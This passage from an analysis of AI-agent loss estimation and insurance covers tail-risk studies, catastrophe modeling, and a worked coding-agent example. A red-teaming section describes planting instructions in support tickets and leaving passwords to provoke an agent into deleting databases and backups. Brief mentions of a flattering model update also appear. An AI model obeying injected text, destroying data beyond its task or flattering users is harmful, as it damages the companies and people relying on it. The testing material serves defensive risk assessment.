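| Engineers' mistakes | Very similar | Company and customers | Usually one company | Same contracts |
| Cyberattacks | Similar for outages, less so for thefts | Company and customers | Sometimes thousands of companies | Similar, plus privacy law |
| Banks' operational losses | Partly similar | Bank | Usually one bank | Banking rules and large fines |
| Nuclear accidents | Different | Mostly society | A region | Special liability laws |
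| Pandemics | Different | Society | The world | Mostly no liability |

The Institute for Law & AI expects insurers to be able to gather data on autonomous vehicle crashes relatively easily, but thinks many of the most significant AI risks will be even harder to price than cyber risks.

An analyst can roughly test a stand-in with even a few AI losses. Suppose 20% of engineers' mistakes cost more than $100,000, but 5 of the agent's first 10 failures do. If the agent's losses followed the same distribution, the chance of seeing five or more would be 3%, so the analyst should look for a better match. The analyst can learn almost nothing about the tail from ten failures. If 1% of engineers' mistakes cost more than $10 million but 3% of the agent's failures do, there is a 74% chance that none of the ten will exceed $10 million.

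An analyst can also check whether the borrowed data includes the same kinds of loss as an AI failure would cause. Xu and colleagues used 10,037 security incidents from VCDB, a public database, to check which kinds of loss their model for AI agents covered. Such a check can reveal a missing kind of loss but can't confirm the amounts.

### Cyber losses

Researchers have disagreed about the tail of cyber losses for more than a decade. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), Maillart and Sornette measured about 950 leaks of personal data by the number of people affected and found a Pareto tail with an index α of about 0.7. In *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest studied more than 2,000 US breaches from a different dataset and found that a lognormal distribution fitted their sizes well. They also found that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent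 over a decade.

In the same year, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy*. They fitted only breaches of more than 50,000 records and found that the index had fallen from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. The results differ partly because the studies fitted different parts of the data. When a curve is fitted to all breaches, the thousands of ordinary ones largely determine its shape. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette also estimated a maximum breach size of about 200 million records. Later that year Yahoo disclosed a theft from 500 million accounts, and another theft from Yahoo turned out to have affected 3 billion.

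All three studies counted records, and the cost of a breach isn't proportional to the number of records. If a breach of ten times as many records costs only five times as much, a tail index of 0.7 for records becomes about 1.0 for dollars. An analyst who applied the 0.7 directly to dollars would make the tail too heavy.

Eling and Wirfs avoided this problem in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (2019) by using 1,579 losses recorded in money. They modeled ordinary and extreme losses separately, with a generalized Pareto distribution for the extremes. The index of 0.6 to 0.7 that Chen and Wang list for cyber losses is based on this work. The losses came from a commercial database of publicly reported cases above $100,000. The public is more likely to hear about a $50 million loss than a $200,000 one, so the tail looks heavier than it is.

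Later estimates still differ. Dacorogna and colleagues preferred an index of 1.24 for complaints to the French Gendarmerie, while Henderson and colleagues found 0.7 to 0.85 for events that hit several organizations, measured by the number of victims. For a mid-sized company with a coding agent, claims from companies of similar size are probably the best starting point. The events that Henderson and colleagues collected are more useful to an insurer worried about one fault reaching many customers.

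### Why bank regulators gave up on loss models

Banks have far more loss data than anyone has for AI. Under the Basel II rules, published in 2004, a large bank could use its own model to decide how much capital to hold against operational losses, an option called the advanced measurement approach. The bank typically fitted a frequency and a severity distribution to each type of loss, simulated many years of losses, and held enough capital to cover all but the worst year in a thousand. Few banks had enough large losses of their own to work from, so the rules required them to also use data on other banks' losses and scenarios written by experts.

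Moscadelli's *The modelling of operational risk* (2004) analyzed about 47,000 losses that 89 banks reported for 2002. As mentioned earlier, it found that α was below 1 in six of eight lines of business. Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin warned in 2006 that mixing different kinds of loss can produce such a result. If even a small share of the losses comes from a much heavier-tailed source, that source eventually determines the tail of the whole sample. Pooling AI losses from chatbots, coding agents and deepfakes would carry the same risk.

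In *A Tale of Tails* (2006), Dutta and Perry fitted several distributions to the losses of seven US banks. They found that the generalized Pareto could imply unreasonably large amounts of capital, and preferred a more flexible curve called the g-and-h distribution. It is reasonable to reject a model that implies a bank needs more capital than it has assets, but the choice of model then depends on beliefs about which answers are plausible as well as on the losses.

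The Basel Committee, which sets these rules, proposed dropping the approach in 2016 and did so in its final reforms of 2017. It objected that the models were too complex and that banks' modeling practices varied so much that nobody could compare the results. The replacement doesn't fit a tail at all. It starts with a charge based mainly on the bank's income, and multiplies this by

ln(e − 1 + (15 × average annual losses / charge)^0.8)

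where the average covers ten years. If 15 times the bank's average annual losses equals the charge, the multiplier is 1. If its losses are twice as high, the multiplier is only 1.24. Regulators may also fix the multiplier at 1, which the EU and the UK have chosen to do, so that past losses have no effect.

Loss models can still be useful. Bank regulators needed estimates of a one-in-a-thousand-year loss that were comparable between banks and hard to manipulate. A company choosing between two backup systems can use a much rougher estimate. But regulators gave up on the models even though they had data on tens of thousands of losses and could order banks to report more, so a similar rule for AI developers would probably fail too.

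### Nuclear accidents and pandemics

People often use loss data from nuclear accidents and pandemics to estimate the cost of AI catastrophes, but these data are a poor guide to the cost of smaller failures, such as a deleted database. Both nuclear accidents and pandemics have published tail indices below 1.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 and estimated the cost of each, including cleanup, evacuation, lost production, fines and $6 million for every death. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60% of the combined cost. For the 59 accidents after 1980 that cost more than $20 million, they estimated α at about 0.55. If the tail is Pareto, the usual 95% range with 59 losses is about 0.41 to 0.69, well below 1.

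Accidents before 1980 had a higher median cost than later ones ($283 million against $77 million) but a much lighter tail. Accidents also became rarer after 1980. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that safety improvements after the 1979 accident at the US plant Three Mile Island may have suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. They also think the industry began reporting more small accidents, which would lower the median without any change in safety. Either way, an analyst who had fitted a distribution to the accidents before 1980 would have badly underestimated Fukushima. Someone who fits today's AI losses could make the same mistake while companies fix the common failures and give agents more access.

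Wheatley and colleagues had to cap the losses to get a finite average. They estimated an average yearly loss of about $1.5 billion with the cap set at the cost of Fukushima, about $166 billion, and about $5.5 billion with a cap ten times higher. The accident data give no reason to prefer either cap.

Wheatley and colleagues also tested the official seven-level severity scale against their cost data. Each level is meant to represent a roughly tenfold increase in severity, but the average cost rose only about 2.7-fold per level. Fukushima would have needed a rating between 10 and 11 to fit that trend. Analysts who convert AI severity ratings into dollars will probably have similar trouble at the top of the scale.

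Some nuclear experts object to such statistics because every reactor is different and the industry fixes the causes of each accident. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers still find stable patterns among clients who learn from their mistakes. They found that the cost distribution changed around 1980, which partly supports the objection, but they found no further change after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The objection is stronger for AI agents because they change within months.

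For pandemics, the best-known study is *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020), in which Cirillo and Taleb examined 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years that each killed at least 1,000 people. They found a tail index of about 0.6 for deaths. The true average is finite because a pandemic can't kill more people than exist, and they estimated it using a "dual" distribution that accounts for this limit. If cost is proportional to deaths, the index is the same for cost in dollars.

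In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner objected that these 72 were the most famous outbreaks in history. Thousands of others may have killed more than 1,000 people without leaving a record. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo replied the same year, defending the use of extreme value theory. The objection is only partly right about the tail index. Outbreaks missing from the data affect the index only if they are above the threshold of the fit. Missing medium-sized outbreaks above it make the tail look too heavy, and historians are more likely to have overlooked those than outbreaks as large as the Black Death. The true index could therefore be somewhat higher than 0.6. Missing outbreaks of any size also make epidemics look rarer than they are.

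Pandemic data are relevant only to AI failures that spread like a pandemic, such as an engineered pathogen or perhaps self-copying malware. A coding agent's mistake can affect only the systems the agent can access and the people who depend on them.

### The nuclear insurance precedent

Trout and colleagues cite nuclear power as evidence that insurers can price a catastrophic risk with very little data. They describe the pricing as "remarkably accurate" from at least the 1970s, based on insurers' estimate of about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). A later study found that this estimate was of the right order of magnitude. A government report from the 1970s had estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years.

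The insurers' estimate goes back to *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), a report on how utilities could guarantee the money for dismantling their reactors. The insurers hadn't published a frequency, so Chernick and colleagues inferred one from the insurers' premiums. Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, had used the same idea in 1973 at a licensing hearing for Three Mile Island.

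An analyst can't infer a frequency from a premium without assuming a severity. Suppose an insurer charges $400,000 a year for a policy with a limit of $100 million, and expects to pay out 60% of its premiums in claims. If every serious accident costs the full $100 million, the implied frequency is

0.6 × $400,000 / $100 million = 0.0024, or about one in 400

If the average payment is only $50 million, the same premium implies one accident in about 200 reactor-years. These figures are invented, but any frequency inferred from a premium depends on the same two assumptions.

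The insurers' estimate was also less accurate than it sounds. According to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), the world has had three to five accidents with core damage, meaning damage to the reactor's fuel, in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or one every 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years. The insurers' estimate was therefore 5 to 12 times too high, and the government's was 4 to 10 times too low. An insurer that overestimates the frequency of accidents usually makes money, so the profits from nuclear insurance don't prove that the pricing was accurate.

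A worldwide average over half a century may be an unfair test of premiums charged in the United States in the 1970s, when plants were less safe. The later study that supports the insurers is *Changes in Probability of Core Damage Accidents* (1992), by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It estimated the chance that each actual near miss would have led to core damage, then added up those chances for each year. This method is sensible, but it produces a model's estimate rather than a count of accidents.

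By 1979, US commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years and had one serious accident, at Three Mile Island. That gives a 95% range for the frequency of about one in 90 to one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The range includes the insurers' estimate and, barely, the government's, so the accident count can't show which is right. Chernick and colleagues finished their report in November 1981, so the insurers may already have raised their premiums in response to the accident.

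Even if the frequency estimate was right, the insurers didn't have to estimate the tail of the severity distribution, because policy limits capped their losses. Federal law also limited the total compensation available. Synapse Energy Economics' *Financial Insecurity* (2002) reports that the required protection rose from $560 million to $9.3 billion after Three Mile Island. The earlier $560 million is about 0.3% of what Fukushima cost. Reitze and Rowe (1987) thought the industry's liability insurance was inadequate and proposed that utilities set up their own fund to compensate victims.

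The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, has similarly argued that the nuclear industry's risk assessments calculate the probability of accidents without evaluating their consequences. Nuclear power is therefore a good precedent for estimating how often a capped loss will occur, but it is little help in estimating how large an uncapped loss could be.

AI insurers may find even the frequency harder to estimate. Reddy, in a newsletter on AI insurance, argues that nuclear insurers could build models because reactor designs were fairly stable, physics limited how a reactor could fail, and past incidents provided data. AI agents have no such physical limits, and their developers replace the underlying models several times a year. The nuclear insurers' inspections may be easier to copy. Trout and colleagues report that engineers' findings could change a plant's premium by up to about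 40%, and an AI insurer could charge more for an agent that can reach the backups.

### Perrier's lookalike distributions

*Statistical Scenario Modelling* (2025), the paper by Perrier mentioned earlier, offers a procedure for borrowing a distribution and adapting it to AI. Perrier calls the result a lookalike distribution. The procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the work into stages.
2. Give each stage a distribution of costs or delays without AI, from records or published research.
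3. Replace the distribution of any stage that an AI system takes over.
4. Specify how a problem in one stage affects the others.
5. Simulate the whole process many times and measure the typical and extreme results.
6. Compare the results with no AI, some AI and AI at every stage.

Perrier describes two ways to carry out step 3. The first uses the mixture from the previous section, which adds a small probability, ε, of a loss from a heavy tail. The second starts with the old distribution unchanged, refits it as AI data arrive, and tests whether the same type of curve still fits.

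Suppose engineers' mistakes at software companies follow a lognormal with a median of $100,000 and a σ of 1.5, which has an average of about $308,000. The company assumes that 2% of the agent's failures instead come from a Pareto tail that starts at $1 million and has an α of 1.2. Losses from that tail average $6 million, so the agent's average loss is

0.98 × $308,000 + 0.02 × $6 million ≈ $422,000

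If ε is 5%, the average rises to about $593,000. If ε stays at 2% but α is 1.1, the average is about $522,000. If α is 1 or below, the average is infinite. The engineers' records don't help the company choose among these values of ε and α.

This approach assumes that ordinary AI failures cost about the same as the failures they replace, and that AI differs mainly by adding rare, extreme ones. That is plausible for a coding agent but untested. If agents also make more medium-sized mistakes, or cause fewer mistakes of every size, adding a tail of extreme losses to the borrowed data is the wrong correction.

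Perrier's example is a hypothetical delivery company that uses AI to forecast demand, pick goods in a warehouse and deliver them. The example has two versions of step 4. One uses a copula, a formula that links separate distributions so that bad results tend to occur together. The other uses a Markov chain, in which the system moves between states such as "working" and "major failure" with set probabilities. The table gives the value that only 5% of runs exceed and the average of the worst 5%, in arbitrary units of cost or time.

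| Version | AI used | Exceeded in 5% of runs | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | None | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Copula | Every stage | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain | None | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Markov chain | Every stage | 166.6 | 210.8 |

With the copula, AI improves all but the very worst runs. With the Markov chain, both measures get worse. Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers average costs but makes the tail heavier, although the average rose in the Markov version. Perrier also built the heavier tail into the model by giving the AI systems a small chance of extreme failure.

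The parameters are easy to get wrong. Perrier gives the AI forecaster a 2% chance of an extreme error, drawn from a lognormal distribution with a mean of 3.7. But the forecaster's ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10, so most of the "extreme" errors are smaller than typical ordinary ones. An analyst can catch this mistake by plotting the tail alone before running the simulation.

New data will correct the main part of the distribution long before the tail. If 2% of the agent's failures come from the heavy tail, there is a 36% chance that none of the first 50 failures will. Standard tests of fit also mostly compare the middle of the curve, so a similar-looking distribution can pass even if its tail is badly wrong.

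### Weighing AI losses against borrowed ones

Once a company has a few AI losses of its own, it has to decide how much weight to give them. Actuaries use credibility weighting, which in its simplest form is

estimate = Z × own average + (1 − Z) × borrowed average

Z = n/(n + K)

Here n is the number of AI losses, and K is the variance of individual losses within a field divided by the variance of the true average loss between fields. If individual losses vary a lot, K is large and the company's own average gets little weight. K is small when the fields have very different averages, and the company's own average then gets more weight because a borrowed average is a poor guide.

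With 10 AI losses and a K of 90, Z is 10/100, so the AI data get 10% of the weight. If the AI losses average $2 million and the borrowed ones average $500,000, the estimate is

0.1 × $2 million + 0.9 × $500,000 = $650,000

The company would need 90 AI losses for its own data to get half of the weight, and 810 for them to get 90%.

The formula fails when the variance is infinite, as it is for a Pareto tail with an α of 2 or less. K is then infinite too, so Z is zero however many AI losses the company has. An analyst who calculates the variance from a sample always gets a finite number, but the result can be absurd. For example, the ten losses in the previous section range from $1.1 million to $20 million, and if K is 90, Z is 10%. If the largest loss had been $90 million instead, the variance would be 23 times as large. With the same variance between fields, K would be about 2,100 and Z would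 be 0.5%. The company would have learned that its agent can cause a $90 million loss, yet the formula would give the company's own data almost no weight.

One solution is to cap every loss before averaging, for example at $5 million. The $20 million and $90 million losses then both count as $5 million, so replacing one with the other doesn't change Z. An insurer with a $5 million policy limit needs only the capped average. Anyone exposed to larger losses has to estimate the portion above the cap separately.

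Another solution is to use logarithms. The logarithm of a Pareto loss has a finite variance for any α, so the company can apply the formula to 1/α, the average logarithm in the Hill estimator. The ten losses have an α of 1.15, and 1/1.15 is 0.87. Suppose the company keeps Z at 10% and borrows an index of 0.7 from one of the cyber studies, for which 1/α is 1.43. The weighted value is

0.1 × 0.87 + 0.9 × 1.43 = 1.37

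This gives an α of 0.73 and an infinite average loss. If the company instead borrows the 1.24 that Dacorogna and colleagues prefer, it gets an α of 1.23 and an average of about $5.3 million for losses above $1 million. At this weight, the choice of cyber study affects the estimate far more than the company's own losses do.

Ten losses probably deserve more than 10% of the weight on this scale. Published indices of about 0.55 for nuclear accidents, 0.6 for pandemics, 0.65 for publicly reported cyber losses and 1.24 for the French complaints imply a K of about 11, which gives the ten losses a weight Z of about 47%. Combining them with the average of the four fields gives an α of 0.85, which still implies an infinite average loss. This K is crude because it comes from four studies that measured different things, and it treats their indices as exact. Someone who considers pandemics and reactors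 irrelevant to a coding agent would leave them out and get a different answer.

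## Building a loss estimate from what the system can reach

When an analyst has too few loss records to work from, even borrowed ones, they can list what a failure could damage and work out what each kind of damage would cost. Insurers estimate hurricane losses this way, because severe hurricanes are too rare for past claims to show how much the next one could cost. The method works fairly well for a single coding agent but is less reliable for a fault in an AI model that thousands of companies share.

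### How a disaster model works

Insurers call these models catastrophe models. Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025) lists four parts:

- hazard: how often events happen, how strong they are and where they strike
- exposure: the people and property in the way
- vulnerability: how much damage an event of a given strength does to each kind of property
- financial terms: how much of the damage each party pays for

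Older models had three parts. According to the Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2026), modelers made exposure a separate part as insurers' records became detailed enough to place each building on a map.

Suppose a simulated storm brings winds of 120 miles per hour to a town of 1,000 identical houses, each of which would cost $300,000 to rebuild. Engineers estimate that this wind does damage equal to 20% of the rebuilding cost, or $60,000 per house. Each owner has a deductible of $10,000, so the insurer pays $50,000 per house and $50 million in total. If the storm has a 1% chance of happening in any year, it adds $500,000 to the insurer's average annual loss.

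A computer repeats this for thousands of simulated years. As Milliman's *What is a catastrophe model?* explains, the results give both the average annual loss and the exceedance curve. The chance of losing more than $50 million in a year, for example, is the share of simulated years in which the insurer lost more than that.

The model can estimate the loss even if the town has never had such a storm, because there is more evidence about each part than about the total loss. Weather records cover storms that hit nobody, engineers can test a roof in a wind tunnel, and the insurer has a list of the houses it covers. To estimate the cost of a failure that has already happened, an analyst needs only the relative frequency of each kind of event from the hazard part.

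### What Hurricane Andrew changed

Before 1992, many insurers relied on their own claims history. One rule of thumb, according to The Actuary's *Cat Modeling*, was to double the largest past loss. Churney and Ma (2012), writing for the modeling firm AIR Worldwide, note that no disaster anywhere had cost insurers more than $1 billion until Hurricane Hugo in 1989. The population density of the southeast Atlantic coast had also risen by 75% in two decades, so the old claims came from a coast with far fewer homes.

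Insurers once marked the buildings they covered with pins on a map, to avoid insuring too many in one place. The work was slow, and after years without a major catastrophe, most had stopped by the 1960s and 1970s.

Karen Clark, who founded AIR, built the first hurricane model in the 1980s. She later told Business Insurance that people at the time put the worst case at about $7 billion, while the model's estimates went as high as $60 billion. Even companies that used the model didn't believe it.

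Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in August 1992. Within hours, AIR estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion, and the final total was $15.5 billion. The storm contributed to the failure of 11 insurers and weakened about 30 more. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, then widely adopted the models, and rating agencies began to demand estimates of catastrophe losses. After the record hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, only three very small Florida insurers failed.

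The modeling firm reported this success itself, and one storm is weak evidence about the model's estimates of the most extreme losses. A $15.5 billion loss is consistent with a worst case of either $30 billion or $60 billion.

Later estimates for the same storm better illustrate why exposure matters. AIR calculated in 2012 that a repeat of Andrew would cost insurers $56.7 billion. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) gives current estimates of $70 billion to $100 billion, and more than $200 billion if the storm came ashore 50 miles further north and hit Miami directly. Each estimate assumes the same storm but different property in its path. The same AI fault could likewise become more expensive as companies give agents access to more of their systems.

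### What one coding agent can reach

For the software company's coding agent, the hazard is a harmful action, the exposure is everything the agent has permission to change, and the vulnerability depends on what the company can undo. The company can start with a table like this one, which uses invented costs:

| What the agent can change | Harmful action | Can the company undo it? | Cost to the company |
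|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Adds a bug | Yes, from the version history | $5,000 |
| Server settings | Takes the service down | Yes, within a day | $100,000 |
| Emails to customers | Sends one customer's data to the others | No | $500,000 |
| Customer database | Deletes it | Mostly, from a backup | $1 million |
| Customer database and backups | Deletes both | No | $30 million |

The company can work out the last figure even if it has never lost a database. If it expects to pay each of its 550 business customers $40,000 in compensation, that comes to $22 million. If they all leave, and each would have brought in $12,000 of profit, it loses another $6.6 million. Lawyers and investigators cost $1.4 million. The compensation is the least certain amount, and doubling it would raise the total from $30 million to $52 million.

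The company can also use the table to find ways to reduce the loss. If it split its customers across 11 databases of 50 each and gave the agent access to only one at a time, a permanent deletion would cost about $2.6 million plus legal and investigation costs.

A company can measure some of its vulnerability too. In the example from the first section, 10% of the agent's failures deleted the database, and one in ten of those deletions was permanent because the backup failed. The average failure cost $423,000. If backups failed only one time in a hundred, the average would be $162,000. The company can estimate its own backup failure rate by practicing restores. If it restores its database 30 times without a problem, the rate is probably below 10%, and after 300 successes it is probably below 1%.

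Practice restores don't test whether the agent could delete the backups itself. If it could, data deletion and backup failure would have the same cause and would happen together far more often than the practice restores suggest.

Xu and colleagues propose a general scale for how hard an action is to undo, from 0 to 1. Reading a file scores 0, changing a file with a version history 0.1, deleting something that has a backup 0.7, emailing an outsider 0.8, completing a payment 0.9 and deleting something permanently 1. These scores are the researchers' judgments, and they aren't proportional to cost. In the table above, the permanent deletion costs 30 times as much as the deletion with a backup, but its score is only about 1.4 times as high.

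### Finding the worst case by attacking the agent

To find out which rows of the table are possible, the company can build a copy of its live systems, fill it with fake data, and give the agent the same permissions it has in real work. Testers then try to make the agent do the most expensive things in the table. They might hide instructions in a customer's support ticket, ask for a vague "cleanup", or leave an administrator's password in a file that the agent is likely to read.

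If the agent deletes the database and its backups even once in the test, the $30 million row belongs in the estimate. But the test doesn't show how likely that loss is in ordinary work. Deleting the backups in 3 of 200 attempts doesn't mean a 1.5% chance there, because the testers chose situations likely to cause trouble.

If the testers fail because the backup system rejects the agent's password, the company can drop the $30 million row for as long as the permissions stay the same. If they fail because the agent had access but refused to use it, the row should stay, since different wording or the next version of the model could produce a different result.

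Trout and colleagues want insurers to use such tests much as they use penetration tests, in which hired hackers try to break into a customer's network. They warn that current red teaming mostly tests one agent at a time and so misses failures that arise when several agents interact.

They also report that security researchers found most of the documented weaknesses in AI agents before anyone exploited them at scale, so these findings could serve as near-miss data. One weakness could have leaked customer records from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce, a widely used business product. Testing one company's agent can therefore reveal a fault that thousands of companies share.

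### Estimating losses from an agent's logs

Xu and colleagues go further and estimate a loss for each task an agent carries out. They start from the log of its actions, called a trace. Software sorts the actions into types, such as reading, writing, deleting and paying, and gives each one a score:

action score = difficulty of undoing it × weighted sum of four other features

Each action is scored on four features: how much it affects, how uncertain the agent is, when in the task it comes, and how clearly the log links any damage to the agent. A formula combines the action scores into a chance of failure. The expected claim is then calculated from that chance, the customer's assets and the insurance terms.

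In the database case mentioned earlier, eight of the agent's ten actions only read or check something and score zero. Editing a program scores 0.08. Changing the live database without a trial run scores 0.62 and raises the estimated chance of failure from 5.9% to 22.6%. An automatic rule could have stopped the agent before that step and asked a person to approve it.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 tasks for four types of customer. The average assets at stake ranged from $2,000 for customers who mostly look things up to $250,000 for those who run financial operations. A single price for everyone missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for a price based on the trace and the customer.

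The improvement is smaller than it sounds, because the researchers also made up the losses that the prices had to match. They assumed a failure rate and an average severity for each type of task, multiplied the two to get the "true" expected loss, and generated the simulated traces from the same failure rates. The $569 therefore measures how well the method recovers their assumptions. The method ranked tasks by risk almost perfectly in the simulation, but on 5,000 real traces from coding agents, it gave a failed task a higher risk than a successful one only 64% of the time, and guessing would get 50%.

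The assumed severities matter even more. For coding failures, Xu and colleagues use a lognormal with a median of about $14,800 and a σ of 1. The cyber claims in Verizon's study implied a σ of about 2.1, and the software supply-chain claims about 3. Keeping the median and changing only σ gives:

| σ | Average loss | Chance of a loss above $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24,300 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 2 | $109,000 | 1 in 57 |
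| 3 | $1.3 million | 1 in 12 |

An error of $569 is negligible next to these differences. Xu and colleagues compared their amounts with 31 public cases, and an expert review accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged. They say the review confirms the labels but not the size of the losses, and they don't present their prices as final insurance rates.

Their results on human review are probably more useful. On 1,000 real traces, they sent a task for review only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review. This sent 19% of tasks to review and cut the average loss in the worst 5% of tasks by 72%, to about $3,100. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but flagged 51% of tasks. The dollar amounts are still assumed, but they matter less for comparing two ways of choosing tasks than for setting a price.

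The method also requires an agent with a fixed role and limited permissions. Xu and colleagues exclude general-purpose agents because an insurer can't compare their tasks with one another. The table of assets has the same requirement, since nobody can list what an agent could damage if its permissions keep growing.

### One fault at 5,000 companies

Suppose 5,000 companies use coding agents built on the same model, and an update makes the agents delete data they should keep. The total loss is

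number of companies × share hit × average cost per company hit

An analyst who is unsure about the last two can try a range for each:

| Share of companies hit | $100,000 each | $400,000 each | $2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $125 million | $500 million | $2.5 billion |
| 50% | $250 million | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| 90% | $450 million | $1.8 billion | $9 billion |

The low values give a total loss of $125 million, the middle values $1 billion and the high values $9 billion. The highest total is 72 times the lowest. The cost per company accounts for a factor of 20 and the share of companies hit for only 3.6, so the analyst should spend more effort on estimating the cost per company.

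To turn these totals into a cost distribution, someone has to assign each one a probability. If the low total gets 60%, the middle 30% and the high 10%, the average is about $1.3 billion. Lowering the high total's probability to 2% and raising the low total's to 68% reduces the average to $565 million.

The chance of the $9 billion loss also depends on whether the share of companies hit and the cost per company rise together. If the three levels of each are equally likely, that chance is one in nine when the two are unrelated and one in three when they always move together. They are probably related, because a fault that takes longer to notice will reach more companies and do more damage at each.

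Trout and colleagues found that three providers supply the models behind most deployments, but they mention two things that limit the share of deployments that a failure would affect. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers of AI applications keep another provider's model ready as a backup. An application can switch to the backup when a model stops responding, but the backup helps much less if the model keeps responding and issues the wrong commands, because the application may have no reason to switch.

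The loss also depends on how quickly the provider responds. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily, and withdrew it a week later. A coding agent can delete a database in seconds, long before a response like that. If the provider sent each update to 5% of customers first and waited, a fault that appeared immediately would reach at most 250 of the 5,000 companies.

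Companies that use different models can still suffer losses from the same cause. Three companies provide about 60% of the cloud computing that agents depend on. Many agents also connect to other software through the same protocol, and a weakness in it could affect all of them. A court ruling could make thousands of companies liable at once for damage they didn't have to pay for before. Trout and colleagues also worry that agents from different companies could set each other off, as trading algorithms have done in stock market crashes. They estimate that at most fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time.

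### Why more customers don't dilute the loss

An insurer normally becomes safer as it adds customers. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* notes that when losses are independent, the spread of the total loss relative to its average shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of customers. With 100 times as many customers, the relative spread is a tenth as large.

A shared fault changes this. Let q be the chance of a shared fault in a given year, μ₀ the average loss per customer in an ordinary year, and μ₁ the average in a year with the fault. Xu and colleagues prove that as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

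q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

The number of customers doesn't appear in this formula, so adding more of them can't bring the variance any lower.

Suppose each company has a 5% chance per year of losing $400,000 through its own agent's mistakes, which is $20,000 on average. There is also a 1% chance per year of a shared fault that costs half of the companies $400,000 each, or $200,000 on average, in place of the ordinary losses. The table shows the standard deviation of the average loss per company:

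| Companies insured | Independent losses only | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $87,000 | $91,000 |
| 100 | $8,700 | $20,000 |
| 5,000 | $1,200 | $18,000 |
| 50,000 | $390 | $17,900 |

The shared fault raises the expected loss only slightly, from $20,000 to $21,800 per company. If the insurer charges each company $30,000, it will make money in most years. But in a year when the fault occurs, an insurer with 5,000 customers collects $150 million and owes $1 billion, leaving it $850 million short. With 50,000 customers, it would be $8.5 billion short. However many customers it has, the insurer has about a 1% chance per year of being unable to pay unless it holds close to $200,000 for each of them.

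Insuring companies that use different models helps. If the 50,000 companies were divided evenly among three models, each with an independent 1% chance of a fault per year, the standard deviation would fall from $17,900 to about $10,300. The reduction depends on the number of models rather than the number of customers, and it shrinks if one attack works on all three. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, although none has yet caused a major loss.

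Insurers mostly avoid the problem for now by excluding large outages at model providers and keeping policy limits low. Leung and colleagues found no publicly described product that covers losses when one model's failure affects many insurers' customers.

### What underwriters at Lloyd's expect

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, wrote 65 scenarios in which AI causes an insured loss. They include a ship's navigation system running it aground, a chatbot conversation that leads to suicide, and a smart thermostat that ruins works of art. In mid-2025 it asked its members about them and received 144 responses, almost all from underwriters. Only four scenarios drew enough answers to report:

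| Scenario | Viability (out of 5) | Magnitude (out of 5) | Overall impact (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a firm's clients wrong advice | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| AI malfunction takes a company's systems down | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| Self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| Company recalls a harmful product that AI designed or made | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

Viability reflects whether companies already use AI in a way that could cause the loss. Magnitude is the likely loss as a share of a typical policy limit, and the overall impact is the product of the two.

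The second scenario is the closest to a coding agent's mistake. Of those who answered, 37.5% expected a loss below 15% of the policy limit, 25% expected up to half of it, and another 25% thought it could reach the full limit. With a $5 million limit, those losses would be less than $750,000, up to $2.5 million and up to $5 million. The published percentages for this scenario are all multiples of one-eighth, so probably only eight people answered.

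These ratings are weak evidence about costs. Many respondents found the questions difficult because they have seen few claims and often don't know how their customers use AI. The scale also stops at the policy limit, so a $30 million deletion would get the same rating as a $5 million one. Trout and colleagues suspect that underwriters are too optimistic. In nearly half of the survey's responses, underwriters described customers' handling of AI risk as adequate in most cases, while in a separate survey only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

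The survey has even less information on shared faults. The Lloyd's Market Association drafted two scenarios, one for liability and one for property, that each combined many smaller losses into one, but it later removed both from its list. A widespread failure of automated vehicles stayed on the list but was not among the four scenarios reported.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The nearest real case to a shared AI fault is the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024, though it didn't involve an AI agent. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs with high-level access on its customers' computers, and it sent out an update with a coding error that crashed Windows machines around the world. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike released a fix within about an hour, but airlines canceled or delayed more than 7,000 flights over several days.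 CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 customers, including almost 60% of the Fortune 500.

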